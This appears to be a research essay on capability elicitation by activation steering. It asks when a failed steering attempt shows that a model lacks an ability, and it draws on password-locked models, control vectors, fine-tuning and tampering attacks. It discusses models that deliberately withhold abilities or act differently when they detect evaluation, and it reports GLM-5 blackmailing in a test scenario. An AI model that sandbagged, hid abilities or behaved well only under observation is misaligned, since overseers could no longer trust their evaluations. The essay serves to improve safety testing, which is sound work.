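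*Activation Flow* also tests its vector on a second dataset. It drew its labelled examples from a pool of 80 school science questions, then tested the vector on 100 different questions from the same collection and 100 from OpenBookQA, which was not used to make the vector. Stored answers to the first collection would help little on OpenBookQA. A vector could still carry a general habit, such as avoiding the least plausible option, so transfer to a second dataset makes a false positive less likely but does not rule it out.

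### Packed glasses and dead wires

Philosophers who study dispositions, such as fragility and solubility, have long discussed cases where a test gives the wrong result. A simple theory holds that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes three kinds of counterexample to this theory, and each has a counterpart in steering.

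A fragile glass wrapped in packing material doesn't break when struck. The glass is still fragile, but the packing *masks* its fragility by preventing the break. Similarly, a steering vector that makes a model's answers too short for a long calculation may mask the model's mathematical ability.

In another example, a live electrical wire is connected to a device that makes it dead whenever a conductor touches it. Philosophers call the device a reverse-cycle fink. The test itself removes the disposition being tested. Steering strong enough to erase the information about the prompt is similar, because the model loses something it needs to answer and gets it back when steering stops.

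If steering only masks an ability, an evaluator may still detect it with a different measurement. For example, forced-choice scoring sometimes works when the model's text is incoherent. But no scoring rule can detect an ability in a run where steering has temporarily removed it.

The third example is a false positive. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it breaks whenever it is struck because someone who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears it apart. A steering vector that supplies the answers *mimics* a capability in this sense.

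It is less clear that a lock masks a capability. Handfield and Bird argue in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* that people don't have rule-following dispositions masked by their own contrary dispositions, because at least some of the contrary dispositions are fairly permanent and belong to the person. A password lock is also part of the model's weights and lasts until someone retrains the model. By the same reasoning, a locked model would lack the plain ability to answer and have only the ability to answer when given the password.

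Other philosophers accept that an object can mask its own dispositions. This dispute doesn't affect what we can learn about the model from the password, and it doesn't apply to the side effects of steering, which come from outside the weights and end when the evaluator stops steering.

### Fat-handed interventions

In research on causation, an intervention on X is called *fat-handed* if it also changes something else that affects the outcome. Manipulability theories explain causes in terms of what happens when someone intervenes on them. In James Woodward's version, a suitable intervention on X affects the outcome only through X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys these theories.

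Activation steering is often fat-handed. An evaluator wants to change whether a model withholds answers and see what happens to its score, but the vector also changes the length, caution or relevance of the answers. The score then moves by

change in score = gain from ending the withholding − loss from side effects

A change of zero could mean no gain and no loss (0 − 0), or a gain of 30 offset by an equal loss (30 − 30). The programming results for Qwen3-4B suggest that the gain and loss can be of similar size in practice.

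There may not be a more precise vector to look for. *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (Baumgartner and Gebharter, 2016) argues that an intervention on a mechanism's behaviour also changes at least one of its parts, because the whole isn't separate from its parts. The paper proposes using this fat-handedness as indirect evidence that something is a part of the mechanism. *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms* uses the same idea to explain how a whole and its parts are related without one causing the other.

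Writing out intermediate steps may be part of how a model solves a long problem. If so, a vector that suppresses those steps would disrupt the ability itself. An evaluator who finds that every vector for a skill also changes the length of the answers should consider this possibility before assuming that there is a vector that affects only the skill.

### When a failure isn't an attempt

Defining a capability as reliable success when a model "tries" helps with some of these cases. In Harding and Sharadin's version, the model has to succeed only under some set of background conditions, which include the prompt and the method of choosing tokens. A model counts as trying to do X if being directed at X is the best explanation of its output, so trying doesn't require intentions.

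They turn this definition into a procedure. The evaluator asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards outputs that aren't attempts, and measures how often the rest succeed. The model has the capability if it succeeds reliably under any set of conditions, and lacks it only if it succeeds reliably under none. An evaluator can try only a few sets, so under this definition a failed steering attempt can never establish that the capability is absent. This fits the small change in belief that Bayes' rule gives for a test with a high miss rate.

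A steered model that repeats one word isn't attempting the problem, so its answers don't count as failures. Discarding them can bias the sample, which Harding and Sharadin partly allow for by trusting the result less when fewer attempts remain. In the earlier example with 40 broken answers, the other 60 came from a model that was still underperforming, so most of them weren't real attempts either. An evaluator who recognised this would discard nearly all the answers and correctly draw no conclusion.

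It is hard to tell whether a model is trying to do a task. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing whether a model is trying to add two numbers by checking that its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. But a model that deliberately gives the correct sum plus one would also pass. It answers 58 to both "What is 23 + 34?" and "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", and 59 if 34 becomes 35, so the test would count it as trying to add and failing. Harding and Sharadin say that behaviour alone can't always identify what a model is trying to do, and that evaluators may have to examine its internal computation.

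It is also unclear whether a steered model is the same model as the unsteered one. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters and architecture, and count a fine-tuned model as a new one. If fine-tuning produces a skill with very little computation, they regard that as indirect evidence that the original model already had it. Steering changes what the network computes but not its parameters. One could treat steering as another background condition, in which case a reliable success shows that the model has the capability. One could also treat the steered model as a new model, in which case success is indirect evidence that gets weaker as the edit gets more elaborate.

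### What does it mean to say the capability is there?

Two evaluators who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether a model has a capability, because they may mean different things by "capability."

A realist takes a capability to be a mechanism in the model, so the capability may exist even though the test disrupted its expression. The philosopher David Lewis's theory of dispositions supports this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis thought a disposition depends on a property of the object itself, one that would help cause the effect if the object kept it long enough during the test. Two exact duplicates therefore have the same dispositions, regardless of what is connected to them.

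The best argument for realism starts with two copies of the same weights, one steered until it produces nonsense and the other left alone. It would be odd to say that only the unsteered copy contains knowledge of chemistry, since switching off the steering makes the two identical again. Realism also explains why methods as different as fine-tuning and setting a coordinate recover nearly the same score from a locked model. And it fits the worry behind many safety tests that after a company releases a model's weights, someone will find a better way to bring out what they contain.

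It is hard to say how much help a mechanism can receive and still count as a capability the model already had. With a sufficiently complicated edit, an engineer could make almost any large network produce almost any answer. If any successful intervention proves that the capability was there, then every model has nearly every capability. A realist therefore has to rule out interventions that supply the ability themselves, but there is no sharp line between releasing an ability and building one.

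An instrumentalist avoids this problem by making every capability claim relative to stated means of elicitation. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen treat the packed glass similarly. They say it is disposed to break when struck *without the packing*, and deny that it is disposed to break when struck. Rudolf Carnap was even more cautious in his earlier treatment of solubility. He held that if something is put into water, it is soluble exactly when it dissolves, which leaves open whether a lump of sugar that nobody ever puts into water is soluble.

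*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies a relative definition to language models, sorting tasks by the model's probability of success within a limit on computation. Some tasks are practically impossible for the model, some are reliably solvable, and the rest lie in between. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will almost certainly fail in ten attempts and almost certainly succeed at least once in 10,000. For an instrumentalist, there is nothing more to know about whether the model can "really" solve the problem.

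This reading is useful because it produces claims people can check. "No difference-of-means vector in layers 10 to 20, at any of these twelve strengths, raised the score above 25%" remains true even if another method succeeds later. The reading also suits decisions about particular users. Someone who can only type into a chatbot has no access to its activations, so the abilities that steering brings out may be irrelevant to the risk that person poses. Harding and Sharadin also allow for such claims. On their account, a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to produce harmful text but lacks that ability in that deployment.

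Evaluators usually steer a model to learn what other methods, such as a clever prompt or a month of fine-tuning, might also bring out, but a claim limited to one steering sweep doesn't cover those methods.

Bayes' rule works with either reading of the claim, as long as the evaluator keeps to one. If the claim is that this particular sweep would raise the model's score on this kind of question, the miss rate comes only from sampling error, and a failure on several hundred questions brings belief close to zero. If the claim is that the weights contain a mechanism for the task, the miss rate includes failures at all four stages, and the same result may leave belief at 0.45. An evaluator who reports belief in the first claim as belief in the second will greatly overstate the evidence against the capability.

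### Does the excuse make capability claims untestable?

Side effects are a good reason to discount a failed test only if the test's miss rate, meaning how often it fails to detect a capability the model has, is high or unknown. Researchers can measure that rate by testing for capabilities the model is known to have. If an evaluator blames side effects after every failure without evidence that steering did damage, no result could count against a hidden capability.

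A check that steering works has to involve the right kind of capability. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that adding a fixed vector did not correct a model's errors on medical questions, although the errors could be read from its activations. To check that the tool worked, the researchers used the same code to steer the model towards refusing. At the best setting, the model refused 9 of 50 prompts, compared with 3 to 5 without steering. Five prompts switched from an answer to a refusal, and none of those five switched when the researchers steered the other way.

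This control shows that the code could change the model's behaviour, though the effect is small. It doesn't measure how often the method would miss an ability to reason correctly. In a second check, on 417 questions about common misconceptions, steering raised accuracy by between 0.3 and 3.1 points, and none of the gains was statistically significant. The paper concludes that this form of steering can change behaviour but cannot correct reasoning, though the results would be the same if the method often missed an ability to reason that the model does have.

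Suppose instead that an evaluator tests a procedure on 20 models with a known capability of the right kind, and it misses the capability in 2 of them. The estimated miss rate is 10%, and a failure on a new model lowers belief in the capability from 0.50 to 0.09. With only 20 models, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 1% to 32%, but even a 32% miss rate would lower belief to 0.24. Someone who still blames side effects has to explain why they would be worse in this model than in the 18 where the procedure worked, and that explanation can be tested.

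The same method can give widely varying results. Le and colleagues trained five locks of the same kind in a 14-billion-parameter model, and their edit recovered 8%, 10%, 67%, 98% and 101% of the gap. They attribute the low values to a search that picked too few layers. An evaluator who saw only one of these runs could have concluded that the method nearly always works or that it hardly works.

The new model may not resemble the 20 in the measurement. Suppose the evaluator thinks that, if the capability is present, there is a 70% chance that the new model is like those 20 and a 30% chance that it is like the circuit-broken models, on which fixed edits failed. The miss rate becomes 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37, and a failure lowers belief in the capability to 0.27. Repeated failures can't lower it below 0.23, because the procedure would fail every time on a model like the circuit-broken ones,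 even with the capability present.

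## What would make a failed attempt informative?

A failed attempt is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability once the evaluator has ruled out other explanations, such as a bad vector, an untested strength that would have worked, damage to the model or too few questions. The checks for these mostly come from separate studies, but one test can combine them. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model is withholding its knowledge of chemistry. The model scores about 25% on four-option chemistry questions, as it would by guessing, and the evaluator wants to know whether steering could raise that score.

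### A trial run on a model that knows the answers

The evaluator first takes a similar model that certainly has the chemistry knowledge, locks it, and runs the whole procedure on it, including the choice of vector, layers and strengths. If the procedure unlocks this model, a later failure on the real target can't be explained by the method never working. Repeating the trial on several locked models gives an estimate of the miss rate, which the evaluator needs to apply Bayes' rule.

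The trial should use only information the evaluator will also have about the real target. Le and colleagues took their vectors from unlocked models, which isn't possible when nobody knows the password. The test in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (2025) was closer to real conditions. The researchers trained a model to write Python type hints (notes on the kind of data a function handles) when evaluated but not when deployed. They steered it to act as if deployed, using a vector computed from the model before this training. The result is encouraging, but writing type hints is a habit, and a hidden ability to solve problems may be harder to bring out.

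It is also hard to know how similar the trial model needs to be. When Le and colleagues locked Gemma-2-9B themselves, their edit recovered 99% of the gap. On the locked Gemma-2-9B from *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered only 44%. The questions differed too, so the lock may not explain the whole difference. Still, an evaluator who had tried only one of these locks would have a poor idea of the miss rate. It is safer to try several kinds of lock and report the worst result along with the average.

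### Random vectors and unrelated vectors

The evaluator repeats the test with random vectors of the same size to separate the effect of the steering vector's direction from that of disturbing the model. If the random vectors lower the model's scores on other subjects as much as the steering vector does, the steering is too strong. If only the steering vector lowers those scores, the damage comes from what it represents, and a different vector intended for the same purpose might avoid it.

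Random vectors may be too mild a comparison. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction the model uses. The difference between the activations on two real sentences is probably more closely aligned with some of those directions, even if the sentences have nothing to do with the test. The evaluator therefore also needs vectors built in the same way as the real one but from an irrelevant contrast.

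Large laboratories already use such controls, but to test how a model behaves rather than what it can do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, has a section on inhibiting the model's internal representations of being evaluated. Such experiments check whether a model behaves well only because it detects a test. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card about one of them. Under one steering vector, the model misbehaved more often than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other vectors and the random controls had "substantially smaller effects".

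A replication on another model gave a less reassuring result. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* (Smith), an AI-generated news summary, reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, steered the open-weights model GLM-5 in a scenario where it could blackmail someone. One control vector, made from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf, changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector meant to suppress the model's awareness of the test.

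Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail. Steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail, and the model often wrote that it was in an evaluation. A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce such opposite effects. The team also monitored scores on mathematics and on calling software tools to check that steering hadn't badly damaged the model. According to Smith, the researchers still think Anthropic's experiments probably show real changes in behaviour under evaluation, but want more work before anyone relies on those experiments.

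The two results don't strictly conflict, since the models, vectors and strengths differed, but they show that a single control vector is not enough. With 19 unrelated vectors, a real vector no different from them would have the largest effect only one time in 20. For a negative result, the same set shows how much the chemistry score varies when nothing relevant has changed. If unrelated vectors give scores between 20% and 36%, a score of 34% with the real vector is not evidence of hidden knowledge, and the test could easily have missed a small improvement.

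### The same edit on tasks the model can do

The evaluator then applies the edit to control tasks that the model can certainly do. These should resemble the suspected ability as closely as possible. For chemistry, they could be physics questions of the same format, length and difficulty. If steering doesn't lower the physics score, damage is unlikely to explain a failure in chemistry. If the physics score falls, the size of the drop helps the evaluator estimate how large an improvement to expect in chemistry.

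Let c be the score from guessing, a the accuracy the model would have if it stopped withholding, and k the share of their above-chance score that the control tasks keep under steering. If the hidden ability suffers equally, its expected score is

expected score = c + k(a − c)

Suppose guessing gives 25% and the model's true accuracy in chemistry is 85%. If the control tasks keep 30% of their above-chance score under steering, the expected chemistry score is 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 43%. If they keep only 10%, the expected chemistry score is 31%.

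Whether the evaluator would notice depends on the number of questions. With 50 questions, the standard error of a guessing model's score is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 points. A score of 43% is almost three standard errors above chance and would stand out. A score of 31% is only one standard error above chance, which luck often produces. To put 31% three standard errors above chance, the evaluator needs

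n = 9 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.06² ≈ 470 questions

A model's score can differ from its expected score by chance, so it helps to set a pass mark in advance and calculate the statistical power, which is the probability of passing if the model has the ability. A model that guesses has about a 3% chance of getting at least 19 of 50 questions right, or at least 136 of 470.

| Share of score kept | Expected score | Chance of passing with 50 questions | Chance of passing with 470 questions |
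|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | about 80% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 31% | about 18% | about 85% |

If nothing else goes wrong, failing the 50-question test lowers belief in the capability from 0.50 to about 0.17 in the first case and only to 0.46 in the second.

Asking more questions can't always compensate for damage. Halving the share that survives quadruples the number of questions needed, so at 5% the evaluator would need nearly 1,900. Weaker steering would usually be more efficient. The evaluator also has to measure the surviving share, k, accurately. With 50 control questions, a measured share of 10% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the true share could easily be zero or 20%. Several hundred control questions would reduce this uncertainty.

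Few steering studies state the smallest effect they could have detected. Ong and colleagues do, reporting that their design could pick up side effects of 0.10 to 0.12 points on a four-point scale, about half the median effect they found. A negative result needs a similar figure, because finding no improvement on 50 questions may only rule out an improvement larger than about 13 percentage points.

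### When the control tasks mislead

All of this assumes that steering harms the hidden ability as much as it harms the control tasks. That assumption can fail if, for example, the hidden ability takes more steps than the control tasks. If steering lowers the chance of getting each step right to 90%, the model would solve a three-step problem 73% of the time but a ten-step problem only 35% of the time. Using short physics questions as control tasks would then underestimate how much steering harms performance on long chemistry problems.

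The loss of accuracy can also depend on the subject. When Maraia and colleagues steered models to ignore the content of arguments, accuracy fell more on factual subjects than on formal logic. A vector built from refusals to answer chemistry questions might reduce accuracy in chemistry but not in physics. The assumption can also fail in the other direction, and the evaluator will then ask more questions than necessary.

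In a locked model, the researcher can avoid the assumption by entering the password, applying the same edit and measuring the ability itself. Le and colleagues did this throughout. In one run on StarCoder2-7B, a programming model, the edit recovered 82% of the gap but lowered the score with the password by 12 points, so damage from the edit probably caused part of the shortfall. Nobody can do this with the real target, so the best substitute is a range of control tasks, some of them longer and harder than the test questions. The number of questions is then based on the lowest share of performance that survives the edit on any control task.

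### Choosing strengths, layers and vectors

The control tasks also help the evaluator choose which strengths to test. The evaluator can first find the strength at which those tasks lose half their above-chance score, then test ten or more strengths between zero and a little beyond that point. Plotting the chemistry score, the control score and the text quality at every strength, instead of reporting only the best score, lets readers see whether the sweep skipped a usable range.

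Even a fine sweep doesn't show that the vector had its intended effect. The chemistry score could stay flat while the control score fell from normal to chance because the vector damaged the model without making it more likely to answer. The evaluator needs separate evidence of the intended effect. With an honesty vector, for instance, they could tell the model to conceal a harmless fact and check whether steering makes it reveal the fact. If it doesn't, the flat chemistry score is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

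A model may be withholding answers for different reasons, so the evaluator should build vectors from several contrasts and apply them at early, middle and late layers, separately and together. This makes a wrong direction or layer a less likely explanation for failure, but it also makes it more likely that some setting will pass by chance. If 20 settings each had an independent 3% chance of a false pass, at least one would pass 46% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower because the settings share questions. To guard against false passes, the evaluator should choose the best setting on one set of questions and confirm it on another.

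### Steering the response and scoring it twice

A model may fail the test because steering the prompt made it misread the question. To rule this out, the evaluator can run the test again and steer only the response. The second run can't replace the first, because response-only steering can be much weaker, as it was in the honesty experiment by Herbster and colleagues. Le and colleagues edited every position, so their high recovery figures may not carry over to response-only steering. Response-only steering also requires a task in which the model writes something before it answers.

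Scoring the same run by both forced choice and free text distinguishes two further explanations for a failure. If the forced-choice score rises while the written answers are broken, the model has kept some knowledge but can no longer express it. If the written answers improve but the forced-choice score doesn't, the model may need to work through the problem before choosing. If both stay at chance, neither explanation accounts for the failure.

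Free-response and forced-choice scores often agree when an edit works well. For four of the locked models in the study by Le and colleagues, recovery was 93 to 101% when the model wrote its answer freely, much the same as with forced choice.

### Fine-tuning as the stronger test

Prompting and fine-tuning on the same questions show whether steering has missed a capability that another method can find. A good prompt takes little effort and should come first. Fine-tuning has the better record with password-locked models. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a few high-quality demonstrations often brought out the locked ability completely. Reinforcement learning also often worked when the researchers could grade answers but had no good demonstrations to train on.

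Evaluators have good reasons to treat fine-tuning as a stronger test than steering. It can change many parts of the model at once, and training finds the necessary change, so they don't have to guess a direction, layer and strength. If a model has an ability that steering fails to elicit, a small amount of training will often show it.

The weakness of fine-tuning is that it can teach the ability being tested. If the chemistry score rises after the model has trained on 5,000 chemistry answers, the evaluator can't tell whether the training uncovered hidden knowledge or taught it. One remedy is to train the model on a different subject, such as physics, and then test it on chemistry. The same study found that fine-tuning could unlock abilities other than the one in the training examples, even when a different password protected them. A large rise in the chemistry score would then be good evidence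 of hidden knowledge, since the training examples would contain little chemistry. The evaluator can also give the same training to a model known to lack the ability and measure how much that model learns.

Fine-tuning can miss abilities too. According to the password study, it may be unreliable without high-quality demonstrations, which people may be unable to write if the model is better at the task than they are. If steering and fine-tuning both fail, that is stronger evidence that the ability is absent than either failure alone, but weaker than two independent failures would be, because some locks resist both methods.

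### Tampering as a bound on capability

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of prompting with changes to a model's internals. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology and saved eight versions from each training run. Adding one public model brought the total to 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that change only the input and six that tamper with activations or weights.

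The table shows biology accuracy for four of the methods, using the version of each that best combined forgetting with general ability. The original model scored 70% in biology and 0.78 for conversation.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
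| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

An evaluator who tried only input attacks on the second model would have seen a score of 28% and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The third model is also relevant to steering, because its broken text was a poor guide to what it still knew. Unlearning had left it barely able to hold a conversation, yet tampering brought its biology score close to the original.

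New learning can't explain much of this recovery. The stronger fine-tuning attacks trained on biology papers, but they used no more than 128 examples and 16 weight updates. A single update on 64 examples raised accuracy by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. Most of the knowledge was therefore probably still in the models before the attacks.

Input attacks give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so Che and colleagues propose tampering as a more cautious estimate. They compare this to designing buildings for much heavier loads than expected. The better of their two stronger fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models, and matched or beat private attacks from AISI on 60.

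These exceptions mean that tampering doesn't give a true upper bound. The 65 models also aren't 65 independent tests, since they all come from the same original model and most are successive versions from a few training runs. The cautious estimate came from fine-tuning, so the study gives no reason to treat a failed steering sweep as an upper bound. Attacks on activations, which are the most similar to steering, instead helped to predict which models were vulnerable, because they tended to succeed on the same models as input attacks.

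The bound from fine-tuning also depends on how the evaluator trains the model. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap on the circuit-broken models that Le and colleagues made with representation rerouting. Che and colleagues also fine-tuned a model that had undergone representation rerouting, and recovered more than 30 points of accuracy. The models, training data and locks all differed, so it isn't clear which difference made Le and colleagues' models so much harder to unlock.

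A model's resistance to tampering can be a sign that the model is damaged. Tamper Attack Resistance was the only method that mostly withstood fine-tuning, but its models often had trouble producing fluent text. *TamperBench* (2026), a later set of tests for tampering, therefore measures general ability as well as harmful output after each attack. Steering tests also need to measure general ability alongside the capability being tested.

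### What to report

A report of a negative result should state:

- how the evaluator built each vector, and which layers and token positions they steered;
- every strength tried, relative to the typical activation length, with the scores for the target task, the control tasks and text quality at each;
- the scores with random and unrelated vectors, and how many of each the evaluator used;
- how often the same procedure missed the capability in models known to have it, and how those models differ from the target;
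- the number of questions, and the smallest improvement the test would probably have detected;
- the free-text and forced-choice scores, with broken answers counted separately;
- the best results from prompting and fine-tuning, including what the model trained on.
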